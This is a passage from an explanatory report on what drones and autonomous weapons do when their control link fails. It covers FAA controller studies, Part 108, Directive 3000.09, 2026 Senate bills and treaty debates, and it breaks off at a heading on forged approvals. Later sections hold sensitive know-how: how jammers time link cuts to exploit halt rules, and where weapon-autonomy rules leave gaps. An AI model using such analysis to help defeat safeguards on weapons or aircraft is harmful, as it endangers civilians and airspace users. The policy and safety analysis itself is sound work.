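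A designer can avoid some of these failures by having the aircraft choose according to its remaining energy. Suppose it is d metres from home and cruises at speed v into a headwind w. If it has enough battery for E seconds of flight and should land with r seconds in reserve, it can hold for at most

E − d/(v − w) − r.

The longest time an aircraft can hold after losing its control link is its remaining battery time minus the flight home and a reserve. An aircraft 30 km from home with 75 minutes of battery, a 25-minute flight home in still air and a ten-minute reserve can hold for 40 minutes. A headwind of 10 metres per second lengthens the flight home to 50 minutes and reduces the longest hold to 15 minutes. A fixed holding time of an hour would be too long in both cases. If the battery can't cover the flight home and the reserve, the aircraft has to go straight to a nearer site.

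Returning to a moving ship is harder because the aircraft cannot learn the ship's new position once the link is down. The crew could choose a meeting point in advance and keep the ship near it, or plan for the aircraft to land at an airfield ashore.

The stored plan can also go out of date while the link is working. If a controller asks the pilot to fly around a storm, the straight line home may then cross restricted airspace. The pilot therefore has to check the lost-link route after every large change of course, even when the aircraft does not seem to need it.

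### Why other people need to know the route

If an aircraft chose its own route each time it lost contact, nobody else would know where it was going, even if its software could find the safest route. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by looking ahead for conflicts, and they cannot ask an aircraft with no link to turn. *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, a NASA study of lost-link procedures, warns that a procedure very different from ordinary instrument flying could be unpredictable and unsafe. Pilots flying by sight also need to anticipate what the aircraft will do, since they have to avoid it themselves.

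In 2012, manufacturers and operators were using many different procedures for lost control links, according to George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* (2012), the summary of a graduate project. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, sponsored the project because it wanted a quick way to compare the procedures. In *UAS Loss of Link (UL2) Standardization*, Dean, Lubkowski and colleagues (2012) planned to interview pilots, controllers and researchers, turn their concerns into measures, and score sample procedures on each measure. They left the weighting of the measures, and therefore the choice of a best procedure, to the people it would affect.

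Their draft measure of predictability was the time between a controller anticipating the aircraft's first manoeuvre and the aircraft making it. They assumed that a shorter gap meant a more predictable procedure. This makes sense for limiting surprise, because less can change in a short gap, but the controller also needs that time to move other aircraft out of the way. A turn made ten seconds after the controller anticipates it would score very well but leave almost no time to move them.

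### How long controllers need

The FAA has measured how much time controllers want. In *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020), ten working controllers from seven facilities handled simulated high-altitude traffic over the western United States. All but one had dealt with uncrewed aircraft before. Each completed 14 scenarios of about half an hour, working alone without the assistant that many facilities provide.

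In 12 of the scenarios, an uncrewed aircraft switched its transponder to 7400 and later turned onto a new route. Controllers learned the new route in one of three ways, either one or four minutes after the code appeared, and the aircraft turned either two or four minutes after that. Of the other two scenarios, one had a lost-link aircraft that stayed on its original route and one had no lost link.

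Controllers had to enter the new route into their computer so that it could predict conflicts and alert neighbouring sectors. The entry times below are averages, measured from when the controller received the route. Both ratings run from 1 to 10.

| How the route arrived | First entry | Final correction | Workload from the lost link | Overall safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the screen, ready to accept | 58 s | 63 s | 3.5 | 9.4 |
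| On paper | 43 s | 110 s | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| Read out by the pilot | 105 s | 228 s | 5.8 | 7.7 |

With only two minutes' warning, many controllers were still entering or correcting the new route when the aircraft turned. Nearly all entries were complete within seven minutes, but the longest took over ten. Thompson and colleagues recommend giving controllers the route within two minutes and then allowing at least four minutes before the first turn, especially if controllers have to type the route in.

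The evidence for the four-minute delay is mixed. The delay fits the entry times and what controllers asked for, but they rated overall safety slightly lower with the longer delay (8.4 against 8.7), although they felt they had resolved the lost link itself more safely. Four minutes was the longest delay in the experiment, so the results cannot show where extra time stops helping. Some controllers said the traffic put them under less pressure than they could face at work, which suggests that a busy sector might need a longer delay.

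How controllers received the route made a clearer difference. They did worse when they could still talk to the pilot, because the pilot read out a seven-element route over a busy frequency and the controller had to write it down and read it back. With the automatic method, one controller never noticed the small "T" on the screen and so never entered the route. Aircraft got too close to each other three times in the simulation, all in the automatic scenarios, but none of these cases involved the lost-link aircraft, and three cases are too few to count against the method.

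A jet cruising at 330 knots, like the faster one in the experiment, covers 22 nautical miles in four minutes. A good lost-link procedure for busy airspace therefore begins by having the aircraft fly straight on for a long distance. The Shadow turns after 15 seconds, which is acceptable in airspace assigned to it but would leave a controller in the experiment too little time. The FAA requires Wing's delivery drone to respond "immediately", but this need not conflict with flying straight on, because the predetermined response can be to continue for a set distance.

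The researchers considered having the aircraft turn after a set time, but chose a named point on its route because a controller can find that on a map. At 330 knots, a 30-second uncertainty about the time makes the turn's position uncertain by 2.75 nautical miles, more than half the 5-mile separation at which the conflict-warning tool showed a red alert. In the simulation, they could time the failure so that the aircraft reached the point after the right delay, but a real link might fail 30 seconds before the point. The rule must therefore also set a minimum time before the turn, and send the aircraft on to the next point if the first is too close.

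### The Fire Scout over Maryland

All this preparation depends on the aircraft following its procedure. On 2 August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its control link during a test flight in southern Maryland. It should have flown back to its airfield and landed. Instead it flew about 23 nautical miles north-northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control and brought it back. The Navy blamed a software fault and grounded its other Fire Scouts while it investigated.

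Nobody was hurt, but even a controller who had received the correct lost-link route in time would have cleared the wrong airspace. Code 7400 indicates that the link is down but does not confirm that the aircraft has started its lost-link procedure, so controllers still have to watch on radar for the expected turn. The operators recovered the helicopter only because the link came back. Otherwise, they would have needed a way to end the flight that did not depend on the same faulty software.

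### Civil rules in late 2026

In the United States, most commercial drones still fly under Part 107, a set of FAA rules from 2016. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that an operator needs an individual waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight. General Aviation News (2021) cites officials at the radio maker uAvionix as saying that these waivers have mostly dealt with recovery after a lost link. The company sells equipment meant to prevent such losses, so it has an interest in calling for more than a recovery plan. Its point is still reasonable, because a drone that rarely loses contact seldom has to rely on a plan that may be out of date.

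The FAA proposed the general rule, Part 108, in August 2025. Ryan reports that the final version went to the White House's regulatory office for review on 10 July 2026 and has a legal deadline of 7 December. The details below therefore come from the proposal and may change.

The FAA's proposed rule for drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) would cover aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds, including their load. Manufacturers would test them against standards agreed by industry instead of obtaining traditional airworthiness certificates, according to the agency's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*. Much of what a drone does after losing its link may therefore depend on those standards.

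A "flight coordinator" would give the drone high-level commands through its software instead of steering it. If the link is lost, this has the same advantage as remote assistance has over remote driving in cars, because the vehicle does not depend on a person to steer it. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that many operators objected to losing manual control, which is more useful when the software fails and the link still works.

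The rule would also require "adequate communications coverage". Autonomy Global's *Clear Words, Safer Skies* criticises the phrase for having no threshold and suggests keeping the link available more than 99% of the time. That threshold would also need a limit on the length of each gap. One per cent of an hour is 36 seconds, and a single gap of that length would trigger the Shadow's procedure, but 36 separate one-second gaps would not.

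Another clause would in some circumstances require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to these drones. Ryan lists exceptions, including aircraft arriving at or leaving airports. If a drone has lost its link, its supervisor cannot move it and the pilot of a small aeroplane would be responsible for avoiding it, which makes a predictable route more important.

The proposed rule would require operators to report loss of control and unplanned landings, among other events. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* does not list a lost link as a separate reportable event. A drone that lost contact and flew home as planned might not count as an incident, although regulators could learn from such flights how often the return procedure works.

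Under the European Union's general drone rules, which are already in force, most flights beyond the pilot's sight fall into the "specific" category. The operator normally needs permission for these flights, based on a risk assessment that usually follows the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) method. EU product rules also require several classes of drone to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or, failing that, to end the flight in a way that reduces danger to people in the air and on the ground. This requirement allows any of the responses in the table above, but the operator must show that the chosen response suits the place where the drone will fly.

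*Designing C2 Links for BVLOS UAS Operations* puts regulatory obstacles such as SORA first among the challenges for European drone operations, and proposes a modelling method to help engineers design a control link with the risk assessment in mind. To get a waiver in the United States or a SORA permit in Europe, an operator has to persuade an official that its own lost-link procedure is good enough. Neither arrangement gives controllers or other pilots one standard procedure to expect.

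### When a whole fleet loses contact

According to Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, the US proposal would let one person supervise many highly automated drones in some operations, such as routine inspections of power lines and substations, but only one drone in others. Such limits keep the supervisor's workload manageable while the control link works, but once it fails, the danger comes from how the drones' stored plans interact.

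Drones that share a control station or a mobile network can easily lose contact at the same time. Jamming can have the same effect, and it need not come from an enemy. sUAS News' *Civil Aviation Authority issues guidance as counter-drone technology disrupts UK airspace* (2026) reports that the UK Civil Aviation Authority issued guidance in July 2026 after a "dramatic increase" in radio jamming by the armed forces and police. The increase was mainly due to the spread of drones and the urgency of stopping their misuse.

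Suppose 20 delivery drones lose their link at the same moment and all fly home to a base with one landing pad. If they arrive together and each landing takes a minute, the last drone waits 19 minutes. If each has ten minutes of spare battery, 11 land and nine run out of power above the base. A second pad would cut the longest wait to nine minutes, so all 20 could land. Each drone's return plan would pass a test on its own, so the operator has to test all 20 together.

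The drones also converge as they approach the base, and if every plan specifies the same return height, their paths meet there with nobody able to intervene. The operator can give each drone its own height and landing slot before take-off. Letting the drones signal to each other directly would be more flexible, but a jammer might block those signals too. Each drone could instead land near where it lost contact, which avoids crowding at the base but requires 20 landings in places that nobody has just checked.

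Larger aircraft would create the same problem for air traffic controllers. Thompson and colleagues tested only one lost-link aircraft at a time, and left the case of several aircraft with conflicting procedures to future research. Based on their average times, a controller entering routes one after another could enter roughly three automatic routes, two on paper or one read out by a pilot in the four minutes before the first turn. If five pilots all read out their routes, entering them would take about 19 minutes. Having the aircraft continue on their filed routes, which are already in the controller's computer, would avoid most of this work, provided those routes are clear and the destinations can receive the aircraft.

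Extra links make lost-link events less frequent. uAvionix's *Conducting Extended BVLOS Operations in challenging terrain* (2024) describes a demonstration for the FAA that combined several links so that a drone in difficult terrain did not depend on just one. A satellite link can help when a hill blocks a ground station, but two mobile networks that use the same mast may fail together.

Regaining the link can also cause problems. If all 20 delivery drones reconnect at once and the supervisor needs 30 seconds to check each, the last one waits nearly ten minutes. Each drone should therefore keep following its lost-link plan until the supervisor takes it over, and the supervisor should start with the drones that have the least battery left.

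## Weapons that lose contact with their operators

An armed drone can follow the same kind of lost-link procedure as an unarmed one, circling at a set point and then landing or ditching, but its designers must also decide whether it may attack while out of contact. The question matters most for loitering munitions, small aircraft that circle over an area until a target appears and then dive into it with an explosive charge. An enemy has good reason to cut their links, and most cannot land and fly again.

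In 2012 the United States became the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is usually known as Directive 3000.09. It binds only the department, so it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has also used armed drones. It also excludes unarmed vehicles, mines, cyber weapons and munitions that an operator guides by hand.

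### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons mainly by whether a person selects the target. The last column of the table below adds what each type can do without a link if it has no halt rule.

| Type | Definition | On a dead link |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Once activated, it is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | It can still attack what the operator selected |
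| Autonomous | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | It can still select new targets |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | An autonomous weapon that lets an operator step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs | It can still select new targets, and a distant operator cannot stop it |

A semi-autonomous weapon may, by itself, find and track possible targets, rank the ones an operator has selected, time the shot and home in. It may also operate without a link to its operator. A "fire and forget" missile that finds its target after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if its crew use tactics that make it likely that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. In that case, the human decision is where and when to fire.

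An operator may also select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks. A general class or a type, such as one model of tank, does not count as a group. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, calls this definition the most significant clarification in the 2023 text because it helps settle how much a weapon can do before it becomes autonomous. Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 version.

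The definition does not specify how long targets count as a group. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one.

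A tank moving at 30 km/h covers 10 km in 20 minutes, so 20 minutes after the sighting the scattered tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. After five minutes, the circle would cover only about 20 square kilometres. In the larger circle, the drones are much more likely to meet a tank that was never part of the formation, or another vehicle that resembles one. At some point they are attacking a type of target instead of a group that somebody selected.

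### The lost-link rule of 2012

The first version of the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had an explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If communications were degraded or lost, these weapons were not to select and engage targets that "have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator".

If a pilot marked one truck in a convoy of five and the link then dropped, the drone could still hit that truck under this rule. If the truck drove into a tunnel, the drone could not switch to another. The rule barred the drone from selecting new targets while out of contact and left the rest of its behaviour to its designers.

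The 2023 directive omits this rule, so anyone who quotes the rule as current American policy is relying on a superseded text. Officials presented the revision as modest. In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an article from the department's news service, Garamone wrote that the core of the directive was unchanged. Horowitz, then the responsible Pentagon official, called the revision "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Scharre's commentary does not mention the deletion, but it covers only the changes he considered most significant.

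The reason for the deletion is unclear, but the drafters may have thought the rule redundant. The 2023 text exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from review by senior officials only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. A drone meant to choose new targets after it loses contact has such a mode, so it would need the review unless another exemption applied. The 2012 text had much the same effect, since a weapon that fell outside the lost-link rule also needed senior approval.

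The old wording still had a practical advantage because testers could create the condition it named by switching off the link, then watch what the weapon did. The current test depends on what the weapon is intended to do, so it doesn't cover unintended behavior, such as a software fault that makes a drone pick a new target.

A general duty to minimise failures does cover such faults, and the directive lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure. But it defines minimising as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and adds that this does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never attacking. Whether a drone meets this rule therefore depends on what somebody considers acceptable, whereas an engineer could quickly determine whether it met the 2012 rule.

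### Limits that apply without a link

The 2023 directive also requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete each engagement within a time and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator, and within other relevant limits. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned only time. Scharre reads the new wording as ruling out autonomous weapons with no bounds in time and space.

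A weapon that goes outside its limits after losing its link has to end the engagement, because it cannot obtain operator input. Losing the link does not by itself require it to stop. Suppose senior officials have approved a loitering munition as autonomous, and a commander sends it to attack mobile missile launchers inside a square 5 km on each side for 30 minutes. If the link fails after five minutes, the munition can keep searching and attacking for the remaining 25 as long as it stays within its limits. If the wind carries it out of the square, it has to stop. The 2012 lost-link rule would not have changed this, because it covered only semi-autonomous weapons.

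The directive also does not define the safe state. Ending an engagement could mean that the weapon flies home, ditches in a field or explodes in the air. A munition that ditches with its charge intact becomes an unexploded bomb that a farmer may find years later.

The directive also sets no maximum time or area. A 12-hour search of a square 100 km on each side could satisfy the wording if the commander intended it. The limits serve as advance approval, and a commander who sets them widely has decided very little about what the weapon will hit.

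### No human in the loop required

The American directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. They may exercise that judgement when they launch the weapon. Horowitz observes that no American rule requires autonomous weapons to have a human in the loop, though Pentagon officials, think-tank researchers and world leaders often cite one. Horowitz also told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon, Breaking Defense reports.

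The department has never defined "appropriate". Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats said the vagueness was deliberate because the right level of judgement depends on the setting. Human Rights Watch objects that nobody can tell what level is appropriate or who decides.

The American argument has some force. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, whereas a drone pilot hunting trucks can often wait. But a standard that varies with the setting gives a designer no rule for what the weapon should do when its link fails, so somebody still has to write one for each weapon.

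Armed forces sometimes apply tighter rules than the directive does. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission while an operator only supervises. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator must still make the final decision to attack. The drone could act without this approval, and a commander under pressure might be tempted to drop the requirement when the link becomes unreliable.

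### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Under the 2023 directive, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

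The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon allows for human judgement, stays within its limits, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and has passed a legal review. A modified weapon needs a new review if its software, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures have changed substantially. A version adapted for much heavier jamming might therefore need a new review.

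Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again targeting only equipment
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack

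Scharre explains that in the 2012 text, the exemptions for supervised weapons required people to be at the same place as the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Since 2023, the weapon may be elsewhere on a network or on a ship with nobody aboard, in which case its supervisor needs a communication link to stop it.

The definition of a supervised weapon requires that the operator can intervene even when the weapon suffers a failure, and the directive lists degraded communications as a cause of failure. Taken literally, the definition means a remote weapon of this kind needs either a link that survives jamming or a halt rule that stops it from firing when the link fails. But such a halt rule would leave an uncrewed ship defenceless in an attack that combined missiles with jamming. The directive does not resolve this conflict, and the exemption means no senior reviewer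 has to consider it.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Scharre calls this an "escape clause". In 2012 three officials had to request a waiver together, but now any one of four can do so. The 2012 clause also said that the legal review could not be waived. The current clause doesn't say this, although a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews of all these weapons. A waiver does not remove the limits on time and area, which are in another part of the directive.

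Little is public about how the process works in practice. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. In January 2023 an official declined to discuss individual weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether reviewers ask what a weapon does when its link fails, or what behavior they accept.

### The update ordered in 2026

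The directive may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the defence secretary to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. News searches up to early December found no sign of the update. The Pentagon may have issued it without attracting coverage, and the memorandum called for a classified annex.

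The memorandum does not mention lost links, and its general principles could support either a stricter or a looser rule. It tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid use of AI. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action "as needed". A weapon does not meet this requirement if it needs correction while cut off. An official could reply that good limits set before launch make correction unnecessary.

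The Pentagon is reorganising to use many more uncrewed weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The command is meant to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters.

The definitions have also become a commercial issue. Just Security recounts that in February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had a dispute, partly over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on. A supplier therefore could not keep a remote off switch, and the government would have to control any halt rule.

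### Bills on jammed and disconnected weapons

In 2026, several senators proposed putting rules of this kind into law. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would revive the old lost-link rule. Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, introduced on 4 June, takes a different approach. The Senate Armed Services Committee included a clause similar to Kelly's in its draft of the annual defence authorisation act, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

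| Text | What it requires | Weapons covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 directive (superseded) | No new targets when communications are degraded or lost | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms |
| Schiff bill | No new targets when communications are degraded or lost | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms |
| Kelly bill | Fail-safe mechanisms for manual control when a system is degraded, jammed, spoofed or under attack | Autonomous weapons and military AI |
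| Committee's draft defence act | Fail-safe mechanisms for manual control | Autonomous weapons and military AI |

Schiff's clause would close the largest gap in the 2012 rule by also covering autonomous weapons. If the link failed with 25 minutes left, the munition searching its 5 km square would have to stop choosing targets.

The clause is ambiguous in two places. It covers a weapon that "is, or is part of, an unmanned platform", and a manufacturer could argue that a one-way munition is not a platform. It also bars attacks on "general classes" of target that an operator has not previously selected. This might be read as allowing an operator to select a whole class in advance, such as all enemy tanks, although the same sentence separately bars attacks on individual targets that nobody selected.

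Kelly's bill calls for manual control, which is useful on a crewed vehicle because somebody aboard can take over. It is much harder to provide on a drone 40 km away whose link the enemy is jamming, because the operator's commands have to travel over that link. The bill allows for this by requiring such mechanisms only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". Those qualifications could exempt most of the weapons for which a lost link matters.

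Kelly's bill is stronger on testing. Before the armed forces receive a weapon that can choose targets without supervision, an independent team would have to attack it under realistic conditions, including jamming, false signals and disrupted communications. The Pentagon's director of operational testing would then have to certify it. The Arms Control Association notes that this year's budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds.

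The committee finished its draft on 10 June. The draft largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with substantial parts of Kelly's, and the Republican majority accepted this language into the base text. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law. The Arms Control Association's account covers only the committee version, and the fail-safe clause may not survive negotiations with the House of Representatives. If the clause becomes law in this form, it will require a way to regain control of a weapon but will not state what the weapon must do while no one controls it.

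### The dilemma of the lost link

Supporters and critics of autonomous weapons both use a version of the following argument:

1. A person must decide on any use of force.
2. Links will fail in war.
3. A weapon without a link must either stop or decide alone.
4. Such a weapon is therefore either useless or autonomous.

The arguments for and against autonomous weapons are both weaker than they look. Supporters conclude that armed forces need them because an army whose weapons are useless without contact with their operators will lose wars. Critics conclude that governments should ban weapons that make decisions on their own, and should do so before battlefield pressure makes them normal.

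### What counts as a human decision

A rule that a person must decide on any use of force could require approval of each target or only of the launch. The American directive accepts the second, looser meaning. If a commander's decision to send a munition into a bounded area satisfies the rule, a later loss of the link does not remove the human decision.

Human Rights Watch supports a treaty that would ban all autonomous weapons that target people, as well as any weapon that by its nature selects and engages targets without meaningful human control. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal if people kept meaningful control of them. A drone that chose new victims after losing contact with its operator would almost certainly be banned. A drone that continued towards a tank its operator had already selected probably would not be, although much depends on what negotiators meant by "meaningful".

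The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants a binding treaty. Its 2021 position would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, as well as those used against people. For other autonomous weapons, it calls for limits on targets, duration, area and setting, and for supervision that allows a person to intervene in time. A munition that loses its link can still keep to the first group of limits, but a person can no longer intervene, so it would meet the whole standard only if it stopped attacking.

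The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI rejects weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but accepts that this involvement can be either live supervision or limits that people set beforehand. If the communication link failed, only the preset limits would still apply. US policy is similar, although it refers to human judgement rather than involvement.

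Governments have discussed the question at the United Nations for more than a decade. In 2013 the members of a treaty on conventional weapons agreed to begin talks, and they later set up a group of government experts. The UN then set a goal of a binding treaty by 2026. Just Security reported in July 2026 that the main aims remained unmet, partly because governments still disagreed about definitions.

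More than 70 countries supported a new treaty on autonomous weapons by early 2023, according to Human Rights Watch. The United States opposed a treaty and in 2021 proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support. A treaty that left out the main producers of these weapons would not bind the armies most likely to use them, though it could still make buyers and suppliers more cautious.

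### How far links fail

Jamming in Ukraine has shown that communication links fail in war, but human approval requires a link only when the operator selects the target. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones. Just Security reports that operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, and that the drones could adjust their flight paths even after losing the radio signal.

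Sturdier links, such as the fibre-optic cables that some drones trail, also help. Radio jamming cannot affect these cables, but they add weight and can snag or break. Directive 3000.09 excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand over a wire, so a cable drone steered all the way to its target may fall outside the directive.

A low-bandwidth radio link is another option. An order to stop takes only a few bytes, and a transmitter can repeat it many times, so it may get through when live video cannot. The link would preserve the supervisor's veto, but the supervisor would still need a picture to select a new target responsibly.

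None of these measures helps a weapon that flies far behind enemy lines to look for targets whose position nobody knows in advance. Military planners also want large forces of cheap drones, and a few operators cannot select targets for hundreds of them at once, even with perfect communication links. The same shortage of human attention that stranded robotaxis in San Francisco would then push commanders towards autonomy.

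### Between stopping and deciding alone

A weapon that has lost its link has more than two choices. The table shows how the American directive would probably classify each one.

| What the weapon does after losing its link | What a person decided beforehand | Probable classification |
|---|---|---|
| Flies home, lands or ditches | Where it should go | No attack, so this adds no autonomous mode |
| Circles and waits for the link | Where, and for how long | No attack, so this adds no autonomous mode |
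| Attacks a truck that its pilot marked | The individual target | Semi-autonomous |
| Looks for a particular tank formation | The group | Semi-autonomous while the group stays distinct |
| Attacks any radar of a given type in a set area | The type, the area and the time | Autonomous |

Waiting makes sense when jamming is intermittent. A munition with 40 minutes of power that needs 15 to reach its area can wait for up to 25. If the jamming lasts longer, the munition has to ditch, and the enemy can shoot it down while it circles. Returning home suits reusable drones better than one-way munitions, which may have no landing gear and would carry a live charge back to their own side.

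The most useful middle course is to let the weapon continue to a target that a person has already selected. Just Security cites early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition that could pursue a selected target even if its data link failed. Operators otherwise largely piloted it until the final dive. Continuing to a selected target satisfies the 2012 rule, but it has the usual weakness of advance approval. If a school bus pulls up beside the target after the link drops, the operator may see it from another drone but have no way to call off the attack.

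The Israeli Harpy has been able to find and attack radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s. Few civilian objects emit a signal like that of an active radar, so approving radars as a type of target is less dangerous than approving trucks. However, the signal does not show who is standing next to the radar.

Some weapons may already attack targets without contact with their operators. Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous munition that works where radio control is impossible. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. A 2021 UN report described forces in Libya using the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters without a data connection to its operator. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that the drone acted autonomously.

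These reports are weaker evidence than they may seem. An observer who finds wreckage and knows that jamming was heavy cannot easily tell whether the drone chose its target or continued towards one that its pilot had selected. Only the drone's software and records could show which, and the side that launched it has little reason to publish them.

### What it costs to stop

The conclusion that a weapon without a link is "either useless or autonomous" depends on how often the link fails before an operator has selected a target. Suppose an army launches 100 munitions and jamming cuts the links of 60. Operators had already selected targets for 35 of these, which leaves 25 that lost their links before target selection.

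| Rule when the link fails | Munitions that can still attack |
|---|---|
| Stop every attack | 40 |
| Attack only targets that an operator selected | 75 |
| Choose new targets if necessary | 100 |

In this example, the 2012 rule prevents any munition from choosing its own target, and the force gives up 25 attacks as a result. It can still carry out three-quarters of its attacks, so it remains useful. But the enemy can reduce that share by moving its jammers forward. If operators have selected targets for only five of the 60 disconnected munitions when contact is lost, the force can carry out 45 attacks and gives up 55.

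If munitions that choose their own targets are wrong one time in ten, the 25 additional attacks include two or three mistakes. If the commander considers a strike on a civilian bus 50 times as bad as a strike on a tank is good, autonomous attack is worthwhile under the break-even rule for acting on silence only when the error rate is below about 2%. Regardless of this calculation, the law of armed conflict forbids attacks that do not distinguish between soldiers and civilians.

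The two sides also disagree about whether it is a bad result if a weapon never fires. Under the 2023 directive, "never engaging targets" is not the way to minimise failure, because the weapon then cannot carry out its mission. Human Rights Watch replies that never engaging may be the right answer for a weapon that lacks meaningful human control or targets people. An army that expects to lose a battle if its drones turn back will find this hard to accept. Yet the case for letting them continue is much weaker in a town, where a wrong choice is likely to kill civilians, than over open sea, where few other vessels are near a warship and a commander can describe the target precisely before the link fails.

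## Jamming, false signals and other attacks on the rules

Accidental link failures, such as when a forklift parks in front of an antenna or a phone mast loses power, usually have little to do with what the machine is doing at the time. But an attacker can wait to cut the link until losing contact will do the most harm. The earlier estimates of how often a robot stops needlessly, and of when acting on silence is worth the risk, are based on accidental failures, so they don't hold when someone chooses the timing.

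### When someone chooses the moment

If 1% of heartbeats are lost independently, the casting robot misses four in a row and stops about once every 58 days. An attacker can cause the same four misses at any time by jamming the link for 200 ms. If each restart takes five minutes, one burst after every restart keeps the arm idle almost all day. This raises the average loss rate only from 1% to about 1.07%, so an engineer who monitors the average would probably not notice the attack.

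Waiting for eight misses greatly reduced accidental stops, but it only forces the jammer's owner to transmit for 400 ms instead of 200.

The calculation for acting on silence used q, the chance that a proposed action is wrong. Under attack, the designer needs the chance that it is wrong given that no answer came. If silence follows a share a of the wrong proposals and a share b of the right ones, that chance is

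qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

When losses are accidental, a and b are equal and the result is q. For the net-clearing vehicle, q was 3%, below the break-even value of 3.8%, and each cut made without an answer gained $440 on average. Suppose the link fails by accident for one request in ten, and a saboteur who wants the moorings cut also blocks half of the remaining requests that concern a mooring. Then a is 55%, b is 10%, and the chance that a cut made without an answer is wrong rises to 14.5%. Such cuts now lose about $5,560 each on average.

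Earlier trials would not reveal this, because a vehicle can make hundreds of safe cuts during accidental losses of contact before anyone attacks it. If the vehicle instead refuses to cut without an answer, the saboteur can block the link when a cut is most urgent, such as when a net has trapped a diver. The designer therefore has to consider what the vehicle would do if contact failed at the worst moment, as well as how often contact fails.

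### Four attacks and their defences

| Attack | What it exploits | Main defence | Cost of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the link | The halt rule or the default on silence | A second link, changing frequencies, a cable | Money and weight; a cable also limits range |
| Forging an approval or replaying an old one | The machine cannot see who sent the message | Authentication and freshness checks | Longer messages, secret keys to protect, some genuine orders rejected |
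| Feeding false position or sensor data | A response that is safe only if the machine knows where it is | Independent navigation, signed satellite data | Extra sensors and computing, more false alarms |
| Flooding the approver | A person can judge only a few requests at a time | Limits on requests | Some genuine requests get no answer |

A drone that can change frequencies forces a jammer to cover more of the radio spectrum. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, describes how small attack drones in Ukraine spread from two main control bands in 2023 to frequencies between about 300 and 1,200 megahertz. Jammers along the front could not cover the whole range. But using many frequencies requires more complex radios at both ends of the link, and a strong enough jammer near the receiver may still block every frequency.

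### Forged and repeated approvals

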